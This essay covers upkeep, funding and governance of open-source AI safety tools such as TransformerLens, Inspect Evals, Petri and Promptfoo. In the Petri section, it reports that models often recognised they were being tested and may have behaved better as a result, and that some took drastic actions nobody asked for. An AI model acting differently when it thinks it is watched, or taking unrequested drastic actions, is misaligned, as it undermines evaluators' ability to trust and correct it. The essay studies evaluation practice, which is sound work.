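TransformerLens has had one primary maintainer at a time and has continued through several changes of maintainer. Neel Nanda created it, and Joseph Bloom later helped run it. At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over. Meyer began part-time in April.

When Meyer started working on TransformerLens, he found a queue of pull requests, many of which had waited a long time for a reply. He writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he and the contributors dealt with all of them in his first month, merging about 30 from around 20 people. The list of reported bugs and requests was still full. Evidently, the project had enough people willing to write code before Meyer arrived, but nobody with the time and authority to accept it.

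Meyer hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year. He later asked on Manifund for $10,000 to pay for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. Raising the full goal of $30,000 would have let him manage the library until the end of 2025. Nanda said he had suggested the application and had funded two months, and declared that some of his own projects would benefit. Meyer reported in a later update that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

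The grant was for a redesign of TransformerLens. Contributors had to rewrite each new kind of model inside the library to support it, which took considerable effort and could introduce errors. Meyer's new system keeps the model's original code and connects it to the library through an adapter. He expected to produce a test version in two months, but the finished release, version 3.0, took more than a year of development and came out on 17 April 2026. A two-month grant was a poor match for a job of that size, even if more funding eventually arrived.

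By then the library had a new primary maintainer, Jonah Larson, who took over in February 2026. He had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, followed the redesign from the summer of 2025 and started contributing that autumn. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) says that Meyer needed "to take a step back" and gives him much of the credit for the release. Larson does not explain why, so the handover is not evidence that Meyer ran out of money, got a better offer or grew tired of the work.

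The overlap probably helped, because Larson had several months to learn the code while its designer was still around to answer questions. Most of the rescuers in the general studies probably had no such chance. But Meyer got the role through a conversation with Bloom, and Larson came to the project through Meyer. A maintainer with no suitable friend or former colleague cannot find a successor this way.

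The redesign may make the next change easier. Contributors now write one adapter for each model architecture, and Larson wants to document the process well enough that they don't need to know the rest of the system. He is also building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft adapters. If more people can write adapters, the primary maintainer will have less to do alone, although someone will still have to check the results.

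Nanda is one of the clearer examples for people who worry that AI companies hire away the maintainers of public tools. Manifund lists him as head of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and he says he hasn't been involved with TransformerLens for a while. But he doesn't say he stopped because of the job, and he later helped pay for the library's upkeep. A company job can also keep somebody contributing, as seems to have happened with Microsoft's two agent frameworks. The loss is likely to be greater when the new employer doesn't use the tool or doesn't let its staff work on it.

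The succession also fits the view that researchers create tools and then move on because upkeep does little for their careers. Meyer says he is an engineer, not a researcher, and Larson's background is in business software. For an engineer, maintaining a widely used library may be good professional experience. But this is a single project, and its founder has not given this explanation.

### Waiting for a review

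Many people in open source believe that contributors leave because reviews are slow, and projects can do more about slow reviews than about any other suggested cause. Zhang and colleagues write that the speed of early reviews affects whether newcomers return, but they cite earlier research for this and didn't measure review times themselves.

Surveys of successful contributors found similar results. Of the rescuers who told Avelino and colleagues what had helped them, 41% mentioned friendly and active owners or members, and one called the existing maintainer's responsiveness the key factor. For *Why We Engage in FLOSS*, Silva, Coelho and colleagues (2018) surveyed 52 developers who had recently become core contributors to popular projects, and the barriers they named included project leaders' lack of time. But everyone in these surveys had stayed despite the barriers, so their answers can't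 show how many others gave up.

Duong's case suggests that quick reviews aren't enough by themselves to keep contributors. He got most of his reviews within days but still had no secure income. Review delays may matter more to volunteers who don't need an income from the work.

A researcher could use TransformerLens's history to study whether faster replies make contributors more likely to return. GitHub records when each pull request arrived, when a maintainer first replied and whether its author ever submitted another. The researcher could compare people who waited in the old queue with those who got a quick answer after April 2024. Meyer changed other things at the same time, including the tests and the way contributors submitted code, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of speed. It would at least show how many of the 20 or so people whose work he merged in that first month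 came back.

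## Who pays for maintenance, and how much does it take?

Volunteers write contributions without pay, but somebody has to review and test each one and then keep it working, often long after its author has moved on. More contributions can therefore make a project more expensive to run.

Suppose an evaluation library accepts 40 new tests a year, and each takes the maintainers ten hours to review and six hours a year to maintain. Reviewing takes 400 hours every year. Upkeep takes 240 hours a year for the first 40 tests, but 720 once there are 120. If the library then stopped accepting tests, the maintainers would still have 720 hours of work a year.

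Evaluations need upkeep even when nobody edits them, because they depend on other people's software. Arcadia Impact reports that some stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its software. Worse, others can behave differently without anyone noticing. Evaluations in the same package must also use the same versions of outside software, so an update for one can break another. In May 2026, with more than 120 evaluations to look after, the maintainers wrote in Inspect Evals' *About the Register* that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable".

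Handling bug reports also takes time. OSS Funded's *Issue #12* (2026), a newsletter about money in open source, reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, planned to stop accepting reports of security flaws for all of July 2026 to recover from months of unusually heavy reporting. But an engineer at the UK AI Security Institute said that bug reports from users of Inspect Evals had been very useful in guiding the development of Inspect itself.

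### Inspect Evals in autumn 2025

Arcadia Impact had managed Inspect Evals under contract to the UK institute since January 2025. It valued its work up to that autumn at roughly £110,000, including some related work outside the project, and had often also paid contractors from its own budget. Meanwhile, the collection had grown from the about 70 evaluations that Abbas and colleagues counted after eight months to more than 90.

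Arcadia asked the institute to raise its capacity from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0. Arcadia got 1.2, with £53,000 for September to November. It said this was because the institute's budget was tight and the contract's total now had to include 20% value-added tax. If the total had stayed the same, the tax alone would have reduced 1.5 posts to about 1.25. The tax could therefore explain most of the cut, but not why the institute turned down the increase.

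The project had promised contributors and users that it would meet these targets:

- a first response to a pull request within three days, and follow-up responses within 24 hours;
- a response to a bug report within three days, usually with the bug fixed.

Arcadia estimated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet the targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. It didn't say what period these hours covered, but it was probably a week, since 1.2 posts at 37.5 hours a week make 45. The staff list is consistent with this, since apart from the technical lead, the four engineers were to work a combined 49 to 73 hours a week. If the figures are weekly, the earlier 1.5 posts provided about 56 hours, so the project was short of its own minimum even before the cut.

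The estimate of 68 hours may have been too low because it left out any growth in demand and urgent requests from prominent users, some of which needed an answer within about a day. But Arcadia made the estimate while asking for money and didn't publish the data behind it.

Meeting the targets would also have done little to improve the tests. Arcadia had asked users for feedback and received detailed replies from six staff at the UK institute and two at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some users didn't trust the tests and ran their own checks first, duplicating work that a shared collection is supposed to save. Users also had to edit the source code to change a scorer, and had trouble running tests on hundreds of machines at once. Arcadia said this was because the original researchers had not designed their tests for uses such as checking a model before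 release, and had little incentive to do the slow work of making them reliable.

Arcadia asked Manifund's donors for $50,000 of bridge funding, which would raise its three-month budget to £90,000 and pay for about three posts. Arcadia said that without the money it would have to cut either its engineers, which would bring most reviews and bug fixes nearly to a halt, or the managers who dealt with users and funders.

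The full team would cost £90,000 a quarter, or £360,000 a year, which is about £120,000 per post or £4,000 for each of 90 evaluations. These are rough figures for what the team said it needed, and they cover improvements as well as routine upkeep. The institute's contract works out higher per post, since £53,000 a quarter for 1.2 posts is about £177,000 per post per year. Arcadia doesn't explain the difference.

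### Who filled the gap?

The money came from regrantors, people who get a budget from Manifund to donate as they see fit. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000. Neel Nanda said he had covered the last $20,000, and Manifund's records show a payment of $19,703. The comments on the appeal don't show who gave the other $20,000 or so.

Hobbhahn and Nanda both thought a larger funder should take over funding Inspect Evals. Hobbhahn wrote that the project was valuable enough to deserve hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. He had made a similar point about Lighthaven, a conference venue, arguing that institutions should fund it because many small grants create too much overhead. Nanda said that evaluations weren't his field and that he was relying partly on the endorsements and the list of organisations using Inspect Evals. His support is therefore weaker evidence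 of the project's quality than that of Hobbhahn, whose company uses Inspect and who had seen some of the tests improve.

It isn't clear whether a larger funder ever stepped in. Jay Bailey, the technical lead, wrote in a forum comment no later than April 2026 that Arcadia still ran Inspect Evals under contract to the UK institute, but that a restructure was under way and he was unsure about hiring. By November 2026, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining the project. The Inspect Evals package page lists the UK institute, Arcadia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, as contributors, but doesn't name a current funder.

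The project has also reduced what it has to maintain. Since 8 May 2026, people who write new evaluations have had to keep the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists the evaluations. This lowers the central team's costs, but somebody still has to maintain the code, and a doctoral student with a finished paper may be even less able to pay for that than Arcadia was.

### Other sources of money

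Projects can combine several kinds of funding, which differ in how long they last and what they pay for.

| Source | How long it tends to last | What it tends to cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Months, with possible renewal | Services the agency needs | Dependence on one budget |
| Philanthropic grant | A fixed term, often a year or two | The purpose named in the grant | Upkeep continues after the grant ends |
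| Regrant | Often one to three months | Whatever the regrantor finds promising | Too small for a permanent team |
| Staff time from users | As long as the employer needs the tool | Features and fixes the employer wants | Little time for other people's code |
| Corporate sponsorship | As long as the sponsor chooses | Anything from one tool to a whole organisation | Changes in company strategy |
| General open-source fund | A fellowship or funding round | Widely used software | Strong competition, uncertain eligibility |

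A government contract can pay for dull but necessary work, because the agency needs the tool to function. The UK institute's contract paid for such work on Inspect Evals, but left one agency paying for something that many others used. Arcadia lists METR, the research organisation RAND and the American centre among the users. The American centre based its version of the Cybench hacking test on the one in Inspect Evals. The appeal mentions no contract with any of them. Each can reasonably hope that somebody else will pay, since the code is free either way.

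Philanthropic grants can be much larger, but they are usually made for a stated purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* records a grant of £1,256,600 to Arcadia, more than 20 times the institute's three-month contract. The grant was for office space, effective altruism groups and building a community of AI safety researchers in London. A charity can therefore receive a large grant and still be short of money for its software team.

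Fixed-term funding is a particular problem for software that has to keep running. Andrew Nesbitt, who built ecosyste.ms to track open-source packages, said in August 2026 that he had kept the service going with a series of grants and contracts, each covering a year or two of server costs, while most of his own time had been unpaid or subsidised by other work. He had also seen good projects close when a grant ended or a sponsor changed priorities. The same could easily happen to a collection of evaluations, which needs fixes every time the software around it changes.

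Regrants are quick and can help a project before larger funders have heard of it. In July 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the insides of models, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who used the money to release the SAELens library. Neuronpedia had never received funding before and later attracted several other donors. But Manifund chose these examples for a fundraising appeal, so they are weak evidence about the average regrant. The pool is also small. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund hoped to raise between $2 million and $5 million for 2026. Funding Inspect Evals' full team would have taken almost a quarter of the 2025 total. Regrants suit a trial or an emergency better than a salary, because month-by-month grants like Duong's for work on Inspect are insecure.

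Organisations that use a tool can contribute their employees' time instead of money, as Apollo Research did with Inspect. Such help may last for years, but an employer will mostly want its engineers to work on what it needs itself, so they are unlikely to prioritise checking a chemistry test submitted by an outside contributor.

AI companies also give money, though not necessarily for maintenance. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, a fund at the UK institute for research on making AI systems act as intended. With support from Microsoft and others, this brought the fund's total to more than £27 million. A thirteenth of that would pay for the full Inspect Evals team for almost six years, so the shortage in 2025 reflected what funders chose to support more than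 a lack of money in AI safety.

ROOST has a broader group of backers. Mozilla's *ROOST* says large technology companies and philanthropies support it, and that Mozilla gave a small seed grant for the Columbia University research that led to ROOST. It gives no amounts, but argues that broad backing means many parties have a stake in ROOST's success. Several sponsors are safer than one, since companies often drop software that no longer suits them. OSS Funded reports, for example, that Intel was ending work on BigDL, a package for running language models on Intel chips, amid restructuring and cost cuts.

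The newsletter also lists funds for open source in general. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, was about to raise money specifically for maintenance, including reviewing code and sorting bug reports. The Django Software Foundation raised its annual target from $300,000 to $500,000, partly to keep paying the Fellows who look after its web framework. Sovereign Tech, a German public programme, chose 14 maintainers, community managers and technical writers for its 2026 fellowships. The US National Science Foundation offered up to $40 million for organisations that support existing open-source products.

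Inspect might have a reasonable claim on such funds because governments and companies rely on it, but the maintainers of a small interpretability library would find it harder to show that it is critical infrastructure. Funding can also be interrupted, as when NLnet, a Dutch foundation, paused most of its calls for proposals while it prepared new programmes. OpenAI's programme for maintainers offers selected people six months of ChatGPT Pro and credits for its models, which may speed up reviews but don't provide an income.

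An endowment, a sum invested so that its returns can fund a project, would solve the problem of expiring grants. If a project could safely spend 4% of the endowment each year, an annual budget of £360,000 would require £9 million. That is hard to justify for one collection of tests, which may be obsolete in five years, but an organisation that maintained many tools could move the money between them as needs changed.

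### Does payment drive out volunteers or buy control?

Omidmand and Nosratabadi found no sign that pay puts off people who work for pleasure, though their data are inconclusive. The effect may depend largely on who gets paid for what. At Inspect Evals, paid staff and volunteers mostly did different jobs. Contractors reviewed and repaired evaluations that volunteers had written, so cutting the contractors would have left volunteers waiting longer. Payment seems more likely to put people off when paid staff take over the interesting work and leave volunteers with the chores, or when two people do the same job and only one is paid.

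Funders' influence is a more serious concern. Arcadia tried to keep some capacity free for urgent requests from prominent users, and six of the eight people whose feedback shaped its plans in September 2025 worked for the institute that was paying it. This is normal for a contractor, and many of the improvements those people wanted would help everyone, but a student with an unusual request might wait longer. The curl project openly made a similar distinction when it said that customers with paid support would still get help during the July pause.

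Money from AI companies creates a sharper conflict of interest, because evaluations measure those companies' own products. A company could skew the results without falsifying a score by paying for the upkeep of tests on which its models do well and letting the others break. There is no evidence that this has happened at Inspect Evals or ROOST. A funder who wanted to avoid the suspicion could pay for the upkeep of the whole collection, make the money conditional on response times, and let the maintainers decide which tests to repair first.

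## Who controls these projects?

A funder's promise to let the maintainers decide is worth little if the funder can replace them. Project governance is the set of rules and powers that settle who accepts changes, who sets priorities, and who owns a project's name and repository (the online home of its code). Four questions make it easier to compare projects:

1. Who can accept or reject a change?
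2. Who decides what to work on next?
3. Who owns the name and the repository?
4. What can users do if they disagree?

One organization may formally run a project while another's employees control which changes are merged into its code. PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use to build and run models, moved from Meta to a foundation in 2022. But as late as July 2024, only Meta's employees could complete the merging of a change, according to *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025).

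Yue and Nagle distinguish access rights, which let people use a technology now, from control rights, which let somebody make the decisions that nobody could foresee and settle in advance. An open-source licence gives everyone access rights but doesn't change who holds control rights, so a company can give away its code and still decide what happens to it next.

### What a fork can't take along

Users who disagree with an owner can fork the project and develop their copy separately. ROOST, for example, has final control over the repositories it hosts, but its *Project Roles* describes the right to fork as "a very real check on that control", because unhappy contributors can leave with everything they have written. The right can restrain an owner who believes somebody might use it, even if nobody does.

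People who fork a project get its code and change history but not its name, so the usual installation command still installs the original. They don't get its paid staff either. Meta's employees made about 71% of all changes to PyTorch up to 2024, so a fork would have lost most of the developers unless those employees also changed jobs.

Users' trust is even harder to transfer to a fork. If a government accepts test results from Inspect, a fork's developers have to convince it that their results are as reliable. They also have to merge each of the original's frequent releases, or the fork will diverge from it. Once two versions of an evaluation differ, their scores may no longer be comparable, and comparable scores are one of the main reasons to share a tool.

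The right to fork gives some users much more power than others. METR, which has its own engineers, could plausibly maintain a fork of Inspect for years. A doctoral student can make one in a few seconds but probably can't maintain it.

### Five ways to run a project

The table compares four safety projects with PyTorch. PyTorch is general machine-learning software, but it is a well-documented example of a project hosted by a foundation. All five projects allow forks.

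| Project | Who accepts changes | Who sets priorities | Who holds the repository | What users can do short of forking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | The primary maintainer and helpers | The primary maintainer | Control passes from one maintainer to the next | Persuade the maintainer |
| PyRIT | Microsoft's team | Microsoft | Microsoft | Persuade the company |
| Inspect | Its developers at the UK institute and Meridian Labs | The same two organisations | The UK government's account | Ask the developers |
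| Osprey and Coop | Each project's maintainers | A technical committee, with ROOST and the maintainers | ROOST | Take a deadlock to the committee |
| PyTorch | Its maintainers, with Meta's staff completing merges | The maintainers, under a board of companies | A foundation | Join the board, if they are a company it will admit |

**A lead maintainer** controls TransformerLens, which is the simplest arrangement. Bryce Meyer could decide to redesign the library, and Jonah Larson could finish the redesign, without a vote. Decisions are quick, and the person making them usually knows the code best. But users can't appeal to anyone else, and they had no formal say in either man's appointment. The project also stops if the maintainer stops responding, as the backlog Meyer inherited showed.

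Companies control some of these projects. Microsoft developed PyRIT and its own red team uses it, so the company has an obvious reason to put that team's needs first. PyTorch before 2022 is a better-documented example of company ownership. Meta ran its own products on the newest version of the code, and the public repository was technically a copy of an internal one. An outsider's mistake could have reached those products, which helps explain why Meta reserved the final step of accepting changes for its employees. Yue and Nagle write that the project's leaders seemed genuinely apologetic about this restriction.

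Meta mostly used its control of PyTorch with restraint. Public accounts describe open technical debate, and the company kept business decisions separate from engineering ones. But even an owner that has behaved well for years has the final say when its interests conflict with its users'. Meta could have stopped supporting a competitor's chip at any time. Users of a company's red-teaming tool face a similar risk, since the company may also sell the models that the tool attacks.

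The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists itself and the nonprofit Meridian Labs as Inspect's developers. The code is in a UK government account whose name still contains the initials of a business department that the government broke up in 2023.

Government ownership makes Inspect independent of the companies whose models it tests, but the government could cut the institute's budget or want different things from the tool. If that happened, users could turn to a fork by Meridian, whose developers already know the code. Most forks start without such experienced staff. Meridian also has its own account, where it publishes an add-on that teaches coding assistants to use Inspect. A fork would still need money and possibly a new name.

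ROOST, a nonprofit that hosts projects, has the most detailed published rules of the safety projects in the table. It provides the repositories, communication channels and some engineers. Its board appoints a Technical Design Committee of people with industry experience, who guide the overall technical direction in consultation with ROOST and the maintainers. Each project's maintainers set its detailed plans and decide which code to merge.

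ROOST appoints the first maintainers, who can add colleagues or choose their own replacements. Regular contributors are strong candidates for promotion. If a team of maintainers can't reach rough consensus, the committee can break the tie. The team records its decisions in public. ROOST can fill a vacancy or replace a maintainer who is inactive or misbehaves, though it expects to do so very rarely.

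Under ROOST's rules, maintainers hold their positions as individuals, even if a company pays them to do the work. If an engineer at Discord maintained Osprey and moved to another company, she could remain a maintainer, and Discord would have no automatic right to name her successor. This helps the project keep maintainers who change jobs, but it can't guarantee that their new employers will give them time for the work.

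Bertucio's *Open by Design* calls ROOST's approach "minimum viable governance", a phrase borrowed from the open-source advocate Sarah Novotny. ROOST aims to add a rule only when a project clearly needs it. It recruited the first committee's members itself, for their experience and involvement in the community, and planned to work out with them, towards the end of their term, how to choose their successors. In the meantime, other people can comment on the plans through public documents and open meetings. People can take part under a pseudonym and without attaching an email address to their contributions, which matters to anyone who works on child abuse or extremism.

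This arrangement gives the board a lot of power. It chooses the committee that sets the direction, and ROOST controls the repositories and can remove maintainers. Contributors have influence through their work and through discussion, but they have no vote. Still, somebody has to appoint a new project's first committee, and elaborate elections would be a waste of time for a handful of contributors.

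The board's independence therefore matters more than the committee's rules. In *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, Khan (2025) reports that ROOST's backers include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, and warns that participants may have competing priorities and that small organisations may lack the skills to adapt the tools. For example, a large platform might want Osprey to handle billions of events, while a small forum might want it to run on one cheap server. The published rules don't specify whose request takes priority.

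A **software foundation** takes over a project from its original owner and gives other organisations a formal role. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced that PyTorch's first board would include AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. The board votes on business questions and can discuss strategic ones, such as which chips to support, while the original maintainers remain in charge of daily technical work. Any member, including Meta, can be outvoted, and the announced members include no volunteers or small users.

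The AI Alliance, a pair of linked nonprofits that support open AI projects, runs its "managed" projects itself, whereas a member organisation keeps control of a "supported" project and gets help with tasks such as marketing or red-teaming. Both kinds of project must disclose who leads them, how they make decisions, and where their code, data and funding come from. Contributors to managed projects keep ownership of their work and license it to everyone, so the Alliance can't later claim to be its sole owner.

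Companies may have commercial reasons for donating software to a foundation. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that in press releases, companies promote the benefits to research but often obscure these incentives. PyTorch said it moved because many companies had built teams around the software and it needed a broader home. Yue and Nagle suggest that sole control had also become less valuable to Meta than the work other companies might contribute if Meta gave it up.

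### Petri leaves Anthropic

Anthropic released Petri, its tool for using one model to audit another, on 6 October 2025. Its developers worked on it through the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. By May 2026, Anthropic had used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company wrote the test, ran it on its own products and published the results.

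Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, illustrates how much the owner of such a tool decides. Models often recognised that they were being tested and may have behaved better as a result. Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite if one looks implausible. The company also rewrote many of the seed instructions that describe the scenarios. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

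The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for such actions were now less obvious, and some models had missed or ignored them. The new version was more realistic, but these models looked better on it without necessarily being safer. That may well be a good trade, but it was Anthropic that made this judgement, which affects every company's scores.

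The same release added 70 seed instructions, bringing the total to 181. The mix of scenarios can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of deception scenarios and 2% of misuse scenarios, while model B misbehaves in 4% and 6%. In a test with only these two types, A has the lower overall rate if more than 60% of the scenarios involve misuse, and B has the lower rate if fewer than 60% do.

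| Scenarios in the test | Model A's expected failures | Model B's expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 deception, 40 misuse | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 30 deception, 70 misuse | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Model A looks worse in the first test and better in the second, though neither model has changed and all the scores are reported honestly. Petri reduces this problem by reporting separate scores for different kinds of behaviour, but it can still occur within a single category such as deception.

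Anthropic reported in January that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 performed similarly well, and better than the other models it tested. To reduce bias, it used auditors from two companies and judges from three. A sceptical reader could still reasonably discount the ranking, because Anthropic owns the tool and its own model came joint first.

According to the news site Signal and Syntax (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 May 2026 that it had handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic said it wanted to keep Petri independent of any AI company so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral and credible. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) also describes Meridian as an independent nonprofit.

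The handover coincided with version 3.0, which separates the auditor from the target. This gives users a little more control, because they can modify either one alone, and somebody who distrusts the standard auditor can replace it without rebuilding the rest. Version 3.0 also connects Petri to Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines a single behaviour in more depth. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use.

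### How independent is Petri now?

Anthropic compared handing Petri to Meridian with giving the Linux Foundation the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. The comparison is only partly convincing. When PyTorch moved to the Linux Foundation, the foundation named the companies on PyTorch's new board, several of which compete with one another, but Anthropic did not name Meridian's directors or funders when it announced Petri's move.

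Both omissions matter. If most of Meridian's money came from Anthropic, Meridian would have good reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, even though the two would be legally separate. Money from the UK government would make Meridian more neutral between companies but dependent on the government. Funding from a mix of competing companies, governments and charities would be safer than either.

The organisations that now work on Petri describe it as a collaboration between Meridian and the UK institute's red team, building on earlier work. The institute also uses Petri for its own tests. A government team that writes part of the code and depends on it is well placed to notice if somebody biases the test in a company's favour.

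But Meridian also develops Inspect with the institute, and its other tools include Scout. This probably makes the tools work better together. It also means many evaluators depend on the same few organisations, and a loss of funding at Meridian could slow several tools at once.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between AI companies and the people who test their models, as well as potential conflicts of interest. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Experts also worried that the companies choose their own reviewers.

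Anthropic later said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need the company's approval to publish.

Because Petri is open source, anybody with access to a public model can test it and publish the results without being chosen by the company that made it. But outsiders need the company's help to test a model before its release, and they may not have the real instructions and software that Dish requires for its most realistic tests. Having a neutral owner for Petri doesn't by itself give them this access.

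The following evidence would make Petri's independence more convincing:

- Meridian publishes its board members, its funders and how much each one gives. The AI Alliance already requires its projects to disclose where their funding comes from.
- It lists the people who can merge changes and their employers. The public history would then show how much Anthropic's staff still contribute and who approves their work.
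- It explains in public why it adds or removes scenarios, and how it chooses the judges.
- All AI companies see new scenarios at the same time, so that none can prepare its models early.
- Meridian keeps a change that makes a major funder's model look worse, despite that funder's objections.

The last would be the most persuasive, because Meridian would have to give something up. Disclosure is much easier to arrange, and Meridian could do it before any dispute arises.

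### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

On 9 March, two months before Anthropic gave Petri away, its rival OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. Promptfoo makes software for evaluating and red-teaming AI applications, including a widely used open-source version. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents.

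In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised users that the software would remain open source, that the team would maintain it, and that it would keep supporting models from many providers. They said that more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo and 130,000 were active each month, but their company had only 23 employees.

In its own, narrower announcement, OpenAI says the team will continue building the open-source project but does not promise to support competitors' models. This may be an oversight, since the founders announced the deal at the same time and were joining the company. After the sale, however, OpenAI decides whether the founders can keep their promises.

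Promptfoo's MIT licence lets people continue to use, change and share the versions they already have, but it doesn't oblige anyone to write new versions or publish future improvements. OpenAI could leave the open-source tool available and put the best new features only into Frontier without breaching the licence.

OpenAI has reasons not to neglect the public version of Promptfoo. Many developers already know it, and bug reports from people who test other models could improve OpenAI's paid product. A tool that worked well only on OpenAI's models would also be less useful to large companies, which often use other companies' models too. But OpenAI has little reason to spend much money on improving Promptfoo's tests of Claude or Gemini if that work brings no customers to Frontier.

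Users can check for neglect without access to OpenAI's plans. They can compare how quickly Promptfoo supports new models from OpenAI and from its competitors, and see whether maintainers from outside the company can still merge code. They can also look for security tests that appear in Frontier but not in the public version. If the gap between the two grew, users could fork the last version they liked, but they would have to replace most of the paid team.

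Petri has moved from Anthropic to Meridian, while OpenAI is acquiring Promptfoo. Neither change settles whether the tool will be fair, since Petri could remain dependent on Anthropic and Promptfoo could remain useful and even-handed. But Promptfoo's users now have a specific conflict of interest to watch, because OpenAI sells models and will own a tool that many of its customers use to find faults in them.

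### Does a new owner change who contributes?

Yue and Nagle's study of PyTorch offers some of the best evidence on this question, though PyTorch is far larger than any safety tool. They examined changes that 4,138 people made to the software from April 2020 to September 2023. Of these people, 1,402 worked for Meta and 569 for other companies. Yue and Nagle identified employers from email addresses and public profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand.

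The researchers recorded whether each person had contributed in each month. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because some companies knew about the plan by then, and compared the year after it with the two years before. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. If the share of company engineers contributing each month rose by five percentage points while the share of unaffiliated contributors doing so rose by one, the estimated effect would be four points.

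The table gives the share of each group who contributed in an average month, calculated from the regression results in the paper.

| Contributors | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Unaffiliated people | 3.6% | about 4% | 4.4% |

Chip makers' engineers became about twice as active, while almost nobody else's activity changed much. Yue and Nagle report smaller increases of 47% for chip makers and 26% for all outside companies together, but their formula divides the increase by the later level of activity. Dividing by the earlier level, as is usual, gives increases of about 103% and 35%.

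The result for all outside companies is weak whichever percentage one uses. After subtracting the change among unaffiliated people, the increase is 3.1 percentage points with a standard error of 2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. For chip makers, the increase is 9.4 points with a standard error of 2.6, which is hard to explain by chance.

Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to what economists call a hold-up problem. A chip maker has to spend engineers' time making PyTorch work with its chips. If Meta later dropped support for those chips, much of that work would be worthless. A company that only uses PyTorch in its own products has less to fear, because it can keep using the software even if it loses an argument about the project's future. Taking sole control away from Meta therefore reassured the chip makers more than the ordinary users.

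An alternative explanation is the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Yue and Nagle tested this by looking at TensorFlow, a similar library that remained under Google's control. If the boom had made chip makers more eager to contribute everywhere, their activity on TensorFlow should also have risen relative to that of other companies. It didn't, so the boom is a less likely explanation.

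A seat on the board doesn't seem to explain the increase either. Microsoft and Amazon joined the first board without contributing more, and NVIDIA joined and contributed less. Yue and Nagle speculate that NVIDIA had never worried much about losing support, because its chips were too popular for PyTorch to abandon.

Meta's engineers became more active during the transition and then much less so, and several Meta maintainers left the project shortly before the announcement. Yue and Nagle report a very small overall increase in one passage and no net increase in another. They warn against assuming that shared control is always better, since an owner that gives up control also loses some of its reason to invest.

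The study has important limits. It covers one transfer of control at one project, and everyone who worked on the project experienced it, so there was no comparison group. Meta also chose when to give up control, perhaps because it already planned to invest less. The paper is a draft, and Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although neither had a role in the analysis. The study also measures only contributions, which don't show whether people trusted PyTorch more or whether the software improved.

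The most relevant result for small safety projects may be that ordinary users responded so little. METR and Apollo Research use Inspect for their own work, much as companies build products on PyTorch, so they might not contribute more if Inspect moved to a foundation. Unaffiliated volunteers showed no clear response either. A project short of volunteers probably has better options than a new board, such as faster reviews.

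The nearest equivalents of chip makers are companies that want a tool to work with their own products. Inspect supports more than 20 AI model providers and several kinds of sandbox, and somebody has to keep each connection working. A company might put more effort into its connection if no competitor could remove it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's competitors may now hesitate to improve Promptfoo, although nobody seems to have measured this.

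Petri could also lose the work of its original owner, Anthropic. Suppose a company makes 70% of the changes to a tool and cuts its effort by a fifth after giving the tool away. The project would lose 14% of its total activity, and everyone else would have to do 47% more to make up for it. Anthropic has a reason to keep contributing as long as it uses Petri on its own models, and Meridian has its own developers. But if Anthropic's engineers stopped contributing, Petri would become more independent and lose some of the people who know it best.

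## Why have some projects restricted outside contributions?

Inspect Evals restricted outside code twice in 2026. In May it stopped accepting new evaluations into its repository, and by late September it accepted code only from people it had already approved.

### From one repository to a register

During the first two years of Inspect Evals, contributors, including the volunteer cohorts, added their evaluations to one shared repository. Users could install the whole collection with a single command. Inspect Evals attributes the move away from this model to two conflicts between things its users wanted.

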